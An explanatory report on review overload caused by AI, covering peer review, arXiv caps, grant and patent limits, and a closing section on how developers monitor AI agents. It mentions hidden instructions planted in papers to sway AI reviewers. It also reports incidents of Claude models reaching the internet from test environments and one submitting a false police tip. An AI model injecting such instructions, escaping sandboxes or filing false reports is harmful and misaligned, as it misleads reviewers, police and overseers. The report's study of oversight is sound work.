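If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no number is equivalent to more than two. Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fighting Fire with Fire* that human reviewers' errors also become correlated if the reviewers all consult similar AI tools or all read the same AI report before forming an opinion.

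Agreement among AI reviewers can't show what they all missed. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those. The 60% acceptance rate doesn't measure how many good papers are among the other 800, but the overlap between the reviewers' picks gives a minimum. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer didn't pick, the first alone picked 30, the second alone picked 30, and both picked six. If the reviewers had picked independently, all three would have missed about 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 good papers. If they tend to miss the same papers, they have missed more. Experts need to read a random sample of the 800 to estimate how many.

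### Writing for an automated judge

Senders can also learn what an AI reviewer rates highly. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports on this weakness, and some respondents to AAAI's survey worried that authors would write for the AI instead of improving their research. ICML hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who broke its AI ban, and most models followed them in tests. A dishonest author could use hidden text in the same way to request praise.

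Software can search for hidden text, but ordinary rewriting is harder to detect. An author can run a paper through a public AI reviewer and revise it until the AI finds no more problems. This is useful when it fixes real errors, but revisions that only hide errors are harmful. A review body could look for harmful revisions by having experts rate a random sample of submissions each year. If the AI's ratings rise while the experts' ratings don't, authors have probably learned to get higher ratings from the AI without improving their work.

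Formal proofs are much harder to game. Better wording can't make an invalid step pass, so cheating would require a bug in the checker or a misleading statement of the theorem.

### Who answers for a mistake?

When a decision is wrong, someone has to explain and correct it. Under ICML's policy, reproduced in Kim and colleagues' study of the conference, reviewers are fully responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever AI tools they used. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can help improve papers but argues that an accountable editor must still decide what to publish.

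Having a person sign off on AI decisions doesn't provide much accountability by itself, because someone who approves hundreds a day has no time to check them and will tend to accept whatever the AI recommends. Bhargava and colleagues propose that journals run their own AI reviewer before human review begins. Authors could dispute its report, and editors would treat it as one piece of evidence. The journal could then record the AI's errors and correct them, which it can't do when reviewers use AI secretly.

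Accountability is a good reason to let people appeal and to give someone the authority to overrule the AI. It is a weaker reason to stop AI from checking findings that nobody would otherwise read, because the review body is also responsible for the findings it ignores.

### Which tasks to hand over

It is fairer to compare AI with real human reviewers, who often disagree, than with an ideal one. In the NeurIPS experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, and in the study of *Nature*-family papers, a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's criticisms. AI scores vary too. In a University of Auckland study described in *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), even the most consistent model gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, since a model that matched its first score 94% of the time would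 do about as well. Averaging several runs would cheaply reduce this random variation, but it wouldn't catch problems that the model misses every time.

Whether an AI check is an improvement depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a body has 1,000 findings, of which 50 are serious. An AI system flags 64% of the serious ones, the rate at which AAAI's system caught planted errors, and 5% of the rest. That makes 80 flagged findings, 32 of them serious. If nobody would have read the 1,000 findings, people can now reach 32 serious problems by reading 80 findings. But if careful reviewers would have read all 1,000 and caught 80% of the serious ones, or 40, relying on the AI instead means missing at least eight more.

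In both cases, 18 serious findings remain among the 920 that the AI didn't flag. The body should keep these 920 in the unread tier and have experts check a random sample. If the body marks the 920 as reviewed, staff will have no reason to look at them again.

The evidence is strong enough to let AI do the mechanical work of checking formal proofs, rerunning reported crashes and looking up references, as long as people confirm what a proof states and look into failed checks before rejecting anything. AI can also group duplicates and search the unread findings for ones that deserve a person's attention. In peer review, it is already useful as an extra reviewer, and it may be better than most people at suggesting how to improve a draft.

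There is much less support for letting AI reject or close findings by itself when a mistake could seriously hurt someone. The AAAI and ICLR trials left every final decision to people, and the decision to reject or close a finding usually depends on its importance, which AI reviewers are weakest at judging.

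## Does it help to limit, price or return submissions?

A review body can also reduce its load before review begins by limiting how much each person submits, charging for heavy submissions, or making senders do part of the work. Such measures do better than hiring under Naito's growth formula, but only if they slow the growth of load. Most limits institutions have tried seem to lower the load once, if at all, rather than slow its growth.

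### arXiv's two limits

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that papers are genuine scholarship before the site posts them. In October 2025 the site tightened its computer-science rules for review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Under *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv will consider these papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. According to 404 Media, arXiv said that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, that language models had made them easy to produce, and that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

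The rule targets a small share of AI-written papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 4,783 computer-science review papers in 2025 and 26,801 computer-science papers of other kinds, so blocking every review paper would have removed about 15% of the AI-written papers. It would also have blocked nearly half of all papers in the Computers & Society category, but 3% of those on computer vision. Computer-science papers on arXiv kept increasing after the rule, and Contaldi counted 33% growth in the first nine months of 2026, up from 24% in the same months of 2025. Moderators may still have saved time if review papers were unusually slow to assess.

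Requiring peer review before a preprint is posted also moves work to journals and conferences, which are overloaded themselves. Another problem appears in a model from *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), where reviewers who rely on AI tend to reject papers that contradict the AI. Those papers would still be available on an open preprint server, but not on one that requires peer review.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. September's 40,363 submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up moderators' time, which could delay other people's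 papers by days or weeks.

Submissions rose another 4% to a record 42,152 in the first month of the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, so one month of data can't show that it failed. But its effect on volume is likely to be small, because most of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors.

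Suppose 950 people submit one paper a month each and 50 people submit five. A monthly cap of two per person reduces the total from 1,200 to 1,050, or 12.5%. If the number of submitters then grows by 20%, the total rises to 1,260, which is more than before the cap.

But Dietterich's argument is about moderators' time, which the cap could reduce by more than it reduces the number of submissions. If each paper from the heavy submitters takes three times as long to check as an ordinary one, the same cap reduces the work by 26%. The delay before a paper appears would be a better test of the policy than the number of submissions, but arXiv doesn't appear to have published figures on delays since the cap began.

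The cap is also easy to get around. It covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but papers that a co-author submits don't count, according to theHigherGeometer's (2026) summary of the rules. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large research groups to take turns submitting. Someone who works alone can't do this, so the cap may hurt an honest, productive solo researcher more than a group that mass-produces papers.

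### Limits on grant applications and conference papers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, accepts at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. NIH (2025) explains that AI tools had let some researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It expected the limit to affect few people, because few submit more than six a year on average. NIH doesn't appear to have published any results on the limit's effects.

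A limit that affects few people can't save much time unless those people submit a lot. It does protect a funder from one person sending dozens or hundreds of applications. But NIH's limit includes resubmissions, so a researcher who needs several attempts uses up the allowance faster than one who succeeds the first time. The European Research Council is restricting resubmissions too. According to *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026), the council's review panels now handle over 250 proposals each, up from between 50 and 150.

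AI conferences have set much looser limits. For 2027, ICLR allows 20 papers per author and the computer-vision conference CVPR allows 25. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 in the previous cycle. ICLR also limits authors who have never published at a major venue to one paper that has no co-author qualified to review.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated this rule and two stricter ones. In their model, each submission gets three reviews of two hours each, and the reviews are about as inconsistent as those in the NeurIPS experiments:

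| Rule | Review hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.0 | 91% | None blocked |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors make up 29% of authors in the model, so the two rules based on past publication mostly affect them. Limiting everyone to two papers saves the most time and treats new authors no worse than others. But it keeps about 6% of the best papers from being submitted, and its benefit depends on authors judging their own work well.

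The model probably makes ICLR's rule look worse than it is. It assumes that new authors are as able as everyone else, so in the simulation the rule blocks papers that are about as good as those it lets in. At ICLR 2026, however, papers with no author who could review fared much worse than papers by the conference's own reviewers. The real rule may therefore block weaker papers than the simulated one, though it also blocks good papers by newcomers who don't know anyone established.

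Limits per author also work badly when papers have many authors. If a professor is one paper over the limit, the conference has to reject one of their papers, which may be a student's only submission. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) proves that, when there are more than three authors, no system can guarantee that authors lose papers only for exceeding the limit themselves. The professor may avoid the rejection by taking their name off the paper. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) suggests that caps mostly lead people to remove their names, although it has no direct evidence. It reports that some people were listed on many ICLR 2025 submissions, but very few were first or last author on nearly as many.

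### What happened when patent offices set a price

With pricing, people can submit as much as they like, but they pay more if they submit a lot. Patent offices have charged this way for years. A patent application contains numbered claims, each defining something the applicant wants to protect. According to Naito, the European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the 15th and each page after the 35th.

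Research that Naito cites found that after the European office's 2008 claim fees, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Honest applicants could therefore avoid the fee without giving up much. It is less clear how much time examiners saved. A study of more than 200,000 European applications found that those with more claims took longer to examine, so having fewer claims probably helped. But if an applicant merges 20 claims that take 30 minutes each into 15 denser ones that take 40 minutes each, the examiner still needs ten hours.

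Applicants also expand the parts of an application that are free. Naito cites evidence that where patent offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, descriptions of inventions have grown longer for two decades. AI makes this kind of evasion much easier because a language model can rewrite an application to fit almost any set of limits.

The US patent office tried a firmer rule in 2007, limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right. No more than five could be independent, meaning they don't build on another claim. After a court challenge, the office withdrew the rule in 2009. Unlike a journal, which can change its submission rules freely, a public body that restricts a legal right may have to defend the restriction in court or get the law changed.

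A fee large enough to make a big company file less would unfairly shut out many independent inventors. Naito therefore proposes requiring people to give up time instead of money.

### How Flow-by-Flow works

Naito's scheme, called Flow-by-Flow, tries to keep the review load within capacity without anyone judging whether a submission is good. It has three parts.

**A load score.** Software counts features such as claims, pages and cited references. It divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field, preferably from before AI was widely used. Any ratio below 1 counts as 1, and the software multiplies the results:

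score = max(1, ratio₁)^w₁ × max(1, ratio₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w show how strongly each feature affects review time, and each institution would have to estimate them from its own records. With all the weights set to 1, a long patent application might score 6:

| Feature | This application | Median | Ratio | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 45 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Pages | 60 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
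| Cited references | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 |

Without the minimum of 1, the short reference list would halve the score to 3. Applicants could then hide a huge number of claims by keeping everything else short.

An institution can **cap review time** by fixing the total hours its reviewers spend, for example at 100 a week, and carrying unfinished work over to the next week. Reviewers then have no reason to skim, even if the load score is wrong. But the backlog still grows if more than 100 hours of work arrive each week.

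**Required waiting.** Each person may send a set number of submissions per period straight to the queue if each submission scores below a threshold. For any other submission, someone has to wait at an office, which checks their identity at the start and end of the wait and then gives them a passcode for that one submission. The wait is a base time multiplied by the score divided by the threshold, and is never shorter than the base time. With a base time of two hours and a threshold of 3, the application above requires a wait of 2 × (6 ÷ 3) = 4 hours.

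AI can write 100,000 applications almost for free, but a person has to do the waiting. If that person's time costs $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60, which is enough to deter bulk applications worth $50 each on average. It won't deter valuable ones. For an application worth $10,000 that scores twice the threshold, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the applicant.

A rich company can pay people to wait, and waiting is hardest on applicants who are disabled, live far from an office or can't take time off. Naito acknowledges this and doesn't recommend the waiting scheme as it stands, but uses it to show that each submission can carry a burden for the submitter without using reviewers' time. Naito suggests that journals and private platforms start with the other parts: limits for each verified person, the score and the cap on review time.

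### What the simulation found

Naito also used the simulation described earlier, with its assumed inputs, to compare the scheme with simply adding reviewers. The full scheme delayed the point at which load exceeds capacity by a median of three years, from year five to year eight. Other assumptions gave different results:

| Assumption | Scheme lasts longer | Tie | Adding reviewers lasts longer | Median gain |
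|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main ranges | 91% | 7% | 2% | 3 years |
| Score, but no limit on the number of submissions | 76% | 18% | 7% | 1 year |
| Limit on the number, but no score | 16% | 29% | 55% | −1 year |
| Score halves the load at first, and the effect fades within 5 years | 20% | 49% | 31% | 0 years |

The advantage depends on how long applicants take to learn to get around the score. If the score's effect fades within about six years, the scheme beats adding reviewers in fewer than half of the runs, however strong the effect was at first. Naito's main ranges assume that the effect takes between five and 50 years to fade, but there is no evidence for those figures because nobody has tried the scheme. Naito concedes that applicants using AI might learn to get around the score within one or two years.

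The poor result in the third row comes largely from another assumption, that running the scheme takes money away from hiring. If a limit on submissions costs the institution nothing, it never does worse than adding reviewers alone. In fields where volume grows by 50% to 100% a year, it does better in about 80% of runs, with a median gain of three years.

That result also needs caution, because the model assumes that a limit for each person will stop total volume from rising above twice its starting level. A fixed quota for the whole institution could do that, but a limit for each person can't if new people keep arriving, as they have in mathematics. The benefit would then be closer to the one in the second row, a median gain of one year.

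Even a successful scheme leaves much of the demand for review unmet. By year ten of the median run, reviewers can handle about 18% of demand if the institution only adds reviewers, and 50% with the full scheme. The institution must turn away the rest, ration it or let it wait.

### Asking senders to do more of the work

Another approach is to leave the number of submissions alone and reduce the work that each one creates.

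A software project could require every vulnerability report to include a working demonstration. This would filter out reports of crashes that never happened, since a computer can run the demonstration before anyone reads the report. It would do little about real but minor bugs, which made up 36 of the 45 findings in curl's November batch. AI has also made demonstrations easier to write, so including one no longer proves that the sender made much effort. The requirement could also exclude a user who notices something dangerous but doesn't know how to write an attack.

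Requiring a proposed fix returns more of the work to the submitter, but a maintainer still has to check the fix, since a bad patch can create a new flaw. The security company Aisle had better results at curl because its engineers stayed involved after reporting a flaw. A project could reasonably expect the same of a company that scans code in bulk, while still accepting an incomplete report from an individual.

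Ending rewards removes one reason to send guesses. But reports to curl rose above their previous level soon after the project ended its bug bounty, so many reporters evidently had other reasons to send them.

Conferences can return reviewing work to submitters by requiring each submission to supply a reviewer, so that capacity grows with the number of submissions. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a system in which AI first turns back poorly prepared papers and one author from each submission helps to rank short summaries of other submissions. Only about 30% of papers get full reviews. In the simulation, the system took 3.4 hours of review per submission instead of six, and it accepted 95.5% of papers that ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% now.

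This assumes that any author can judge summaries as well as a current reviewer can judge a full paper. Nobody has measured that, and some people who submit weak papers can't answer basic questions about their own work. Researchers whose papers were cut early would also get no written review, which would most hurt those with no experienced colleagues to ask.

Software makers are a natural source of data for the vulnerability database because they know which of their products and versions have a flaw. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, proposes an online portal where makers and researchers would submit product data directly. Software would check each entry before a person looked at it. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek's reply to NIST's August request for ideas,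 proposes structural changes to the whole CVE system, beyond the database itself.

Makers could save analysts a lot of time by supplying severity scores and product lists, which take up 80% of the time analysts spend on enrichment. If makers supplied both, and checking them took a tenth as long as producing them does now, each record would need 28% of today's work. A team that can handle 5,300 records a month could then handle about 18,900, more than the 17,223 that arrived in November. But if checking and correcting them took half as long as producing them, the same team could handle only about 8,800.

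Makers also have a reason to play down their own flaws, much as device manufacturers may prefer to label a death as something milder, so analysts would need to audit a sample of the records and let outsiders dispute them. A duty to complete records would be hard on volunteer projects, which already struggle to fix the flaws that people report. A fairer rule would apply only to companies that sell software, and NIST would continue to complete the records for everyone else.

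### When a submission is a warning

A cap on submissions suits journals better than security teams because a delay harms different people. Turning away a conference paper mainly hurts its author, who can send it elsewhere or wait for the next deadline. If a software project turns away a report of a real flaw, the flaw stays in the code, and an attacker using similar tools may find it.

Suppose a project receives 100 reports a month, of which ten describe real vulnerabilities, and accepts only the first 20 for review. On average, it learns about two of the ten. The maintainers' workload falls by 80%, but their users remain exposed to eight flaws that someone tried to report.

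Charging a fee or imposing a wait would be even worse. Someone who reports a flaw for free often gets only thanks, so even a two-hour wait might put them off. Attackers would face neither, because they don't submit reports.

Drug-safety agencies also receive more reports than their reviewers can check, but limiting how many each sender can submit could hide patterns. If a limit on a manufacturer let through only one report in ten, 20 reports of liver failure would shrink to about two, too few to be flagged under the usual rules. Agencies gain more by merging duplicates and accepting standardised data, which reduce the work without discarding any patient's case.

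A security team can still ask a bulk sender to slow down, as some maintainers asked Anthropic to do. This is safer than a cap if the sender retains the unsent findings, sends the most serious ones first and keeps checking whether attackers are using the others. This approach depends on the sender ranking its findings well, but AI tools have tended to overstate how serious flaws are. The team should also keep a separate route, with no limit or fee, for any flaw that attackers are already using.

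## Can people keep up with flags about AI systems themselves?

AI developers also have to check findings about their own systems. They give more and more of their work to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks and sometimes do things nobody wanted. This work produces far more text than staff can read, so software screens it first and staff see only what it flags.

### From agent activity to a human reader

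Usually, a separate AI model called a monitor reads the transcript of each session, which records what the agent saw and did. The monitor flags anything that looks suspicious for a person, who decides whether it is a real problem and how to respond. This is called offline monitoring because the review happens after the agent has acted.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before the human response. The first is activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. The others are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

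Several layers can cut the human workload enormously. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, of which 100 are worrying. One monitor flags 90% of the worrying sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. A second, more careful monitor rereads those flags, keeping 90% of the worrying ones and 2% of the rest:

| Sessions left for people to read | Worrying | Harmless | Time at 10 minutes each |
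|---|---|---|---|
| With no monitor | 100 | 999,900 | 167,000 hours |
| After the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 1,680 hours |
| After the second monitor | 81 | 200 | 47 hours |

Reading what is left after the second monitor would take about six people, compared with 210 after the first. But the second monitor discards nine worrying sessions that the first one caught. If reviewers recognise 80% of the 81 that reach them, about 65 of the original 100 worrying sessions lead to action. A company that published only the first monitor's 90% catch rate would make its oversight look much better than it is.

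### What developers have published

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and that people see only the interactions that appear problematic. Even 0.1% of ten million sessions would be 10,000 unmonitored sessions, and unusual setups may not behave like ordinary ones.

When the evaluation group METR began testing OpenAI's monitoring system, it found that the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all of these runs and all evaluations for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

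OpenAI also said in March that more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. That is how long a case takes to reach the reviewers, and it can then wait in their queue. To tell whether the reviewers are overloaded, outsiders would need to know how many cases each person receives, how long each takes and how many are still waiting.

Earlier in 2026, outsiders couldn't judge how well the whole process worked at either OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff write to imitate a misbehaving agent, but not how many of those attacks the later filters passed on to a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor had caught everything its employees had noticed independently, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

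OpenAI now tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. It also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

A common objection is that a monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its faults. A researcher who works on OpenAI's system accepts this concern but thinks relying mainly on the strongest models makes sense for now. Other monitors, including older models, also check each session. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) raise the related worry that some oversight techniques depend on properties of today's models that future ones may not have.

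Automated reading is expensive, but a company can buy more of it quickly. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing power. If agents do twice as much work, the company can pay for twice as much monitoring. It can't train twice as many expert reviewers that quickly, so either the monitors have to become more precise or people have to read a smaller share of the flags.

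### Problems that came to light late

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models might have reached the open internet. It stopped all such tests the same day. According to Anthropic, the earliest incident it later confirmed happened in April, so the review began at least 12 weeks afterwards.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows how rare serious incidents can be. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. Reading every transcript at a minute each would take one person about 4,000 years of full-time work. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one transcript in 100,000 would produce about 4,800 false alarms, which would take about 800 hours to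 read at ten minutes each.

A long queue of flags is unlikely to explain the delay. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, so there may have been few flags to read, in which case more reviewers would not have helped much.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nobody has shown that overload caused the delay. The session might never have been checked by a monitor or might have been classified as harmless, a flag might have gone unread for a time, or staff might have known about the tip and taken time to investigate. Publishing the date of each step would let outsiders work out which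 explanation is correct.

Some checks can now stop an agent before a person gets involved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

With offline monitoring, an agent may go on causing harm while a flag waits for review. If a classifier has already ended the task, the delay mostly means lost work. At a company running 100,000 tasks a day, a classifier that wrongly stopped one in 1,000 would interrupt 100 tasks daily, which would be a nuisance but usually not dangerous. Automatic stopping suits behaviour that software can recognise immediately, but someone still has to read the transcript when an action looks suspicious only in light of what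 the agent did an hour later.

### Asking a person first

Many agents also ask for permission before they act. Reid and colleagues explain that the software around a model can include approval checkpoints that control how much the agent may do on its own. For example, a coding agent might have to ask before deleting files or installing a program.

One person can quickly receive more requests than they can consider properly. Suppose a programmer supervises five agents, each of which asks for approval 12 times an hour. If a careful look takes 90 seconds, the 60 requests need 90 minutes of attention every hour, so the programmer can consider only 40 of them properly. The agents stand idle until they get an answer, so the programmer is strongly tempted to approve the other 20 at a glance.

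Naito cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation that automation leaves people to watch a system that usually works and step in when it fails in an unfamiliar way, which is the work they are worst at. He also cites Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without having real control over it. A programmer who approves all 60 requests in an hour is in roughly that position, because they are responsible for 20 they had no time to consider properly.

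The approval rate is a poor measure of whether people are paying attention. Suppose 10 of 500 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 490, or 98%, and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. A company that saw a 99% approval rate couldn't tell whether its reviewers had refused five of the harmful requests or five harmless ones.

The time people spend looking at a request is more informative, at least when that time is very short. Nobody can check a 40-line script in two seconds. A long viewing time proves less, because the person may have left the request open while doing something else. A company could learn more by comparing the same person's decisions in quiet and busy hours, and by checking whether they refuse fewer planted harmful requests when busy. The software would have to block the planted requests even if someone approved them.

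People may also give better answers if an agent asks for permission less often. If the agent can read files and edit a draft freely, and has to ask only before doing something hard to undo, the programmer might get 10 requests an hour instead of 60 and have time to consider each one. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and several harmless actions can add up to a harmful one.

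### Limiting the load on reviewers

Reid and colleagues warn that human oversight can become saturated, meaning that agents act faster than people can intervene. Their framework includes three controls on capacity: capping each reviewer's load, slowing the agents when the review queue is full, and planting errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention.

Limiting each reviewer's load protects the depth of review. In the programmer's case, the limit would be 40 requests an hour. The five agents would then get through about two-thirds as much work, unless a second person took some of the requests. The company would notice the slowdown straight away, but it might not notice careless approvals until something went wrong.

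For offline monitoring a limit isn't enough, because the agents keep working whether or not anyone reads the flags. In the earlier example, six reviewers could read 288 flagged sessions a day and received 281. If the agents' activity doubled, the reviewers would receive 562, and the backlog would grow by 274 a day. The company could hold the agents to about a million sessions a day until it had hired more reviewers or improved its monitors. Or it could slow only the agents with the most dangerous permissions, such as those that can change security settings.

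Planted errors help managers set a limit on how many cases a reviewer handles per hour. If reviewers catch about 90% of planted errors at 20 or 40 cases an hour but only 60% at 60, the limit should be somewhere near 40. Without such a test, managers would have to guess, and they would have a reason to set the limit high.

A company that runs its own agents decides how many there are and how fast they work, so it can keep the load within reviewers' capacity if it is willing to accept less output. Most review bodies can't limit their incoming work this way, and Naito's argument that overload persists assumes that anyone may submit work for review. But a company may be unwilling to slow its agents because it could fall behind a competitor that doesn't.

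This option also disappears as agents begin to deal with other organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can limit them as it likes. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so a limit on all agents needs every organisation's consent. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, which has no central authority. A company there can slow its own agents but not the outside agents that send it requests, so it is in much the same position as a journal or a software project.

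### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants. Their makers must design them so that the people in charge can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output
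- stop it safely

The article doesn't set a maximum number of cases per person or a minimum time for each, but it does require oversight to be effective. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably argue that support includes enough time. Naito objects that such rules assume this capacity exists, however much output there is to approve.

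These duties have not started yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act also gives public bodies findings to check. Under Article 73, the maker of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The article will matter mainly once the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

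The 15 days start when the company learns of the incident, not when it happens, so a developer whose monitors missed something for 12 weeks could still report it on time. The rule limits how long a company can keep a known incident to itself, but it puts much less pressure on the company to read its flags quickly.

National authorities have a deadline too, since they must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. An office that can handle ten reports a week can meet this deadline only while its backlog stays below about ten. If 14 arrive each week, it will start to miss the deadline in the third week. EU countries must report to the Commission every two years on whether these authorities have enough money and staff. The reports to the Commission don't have to be public, so outsiders may not be able to compare an office's staff with the number of incident reports it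 receives.

The Act's definition of a serious incident should keep the number of reports down. It covers deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not have qualified had it happened in Europe. A narrow definition spares the authorities the many trivial reports that banking regulators get from banks afraid of being fined for not reporting. But the authorities may also not hear about near misses, which were among the early signs that surgical staplers were dangerous.
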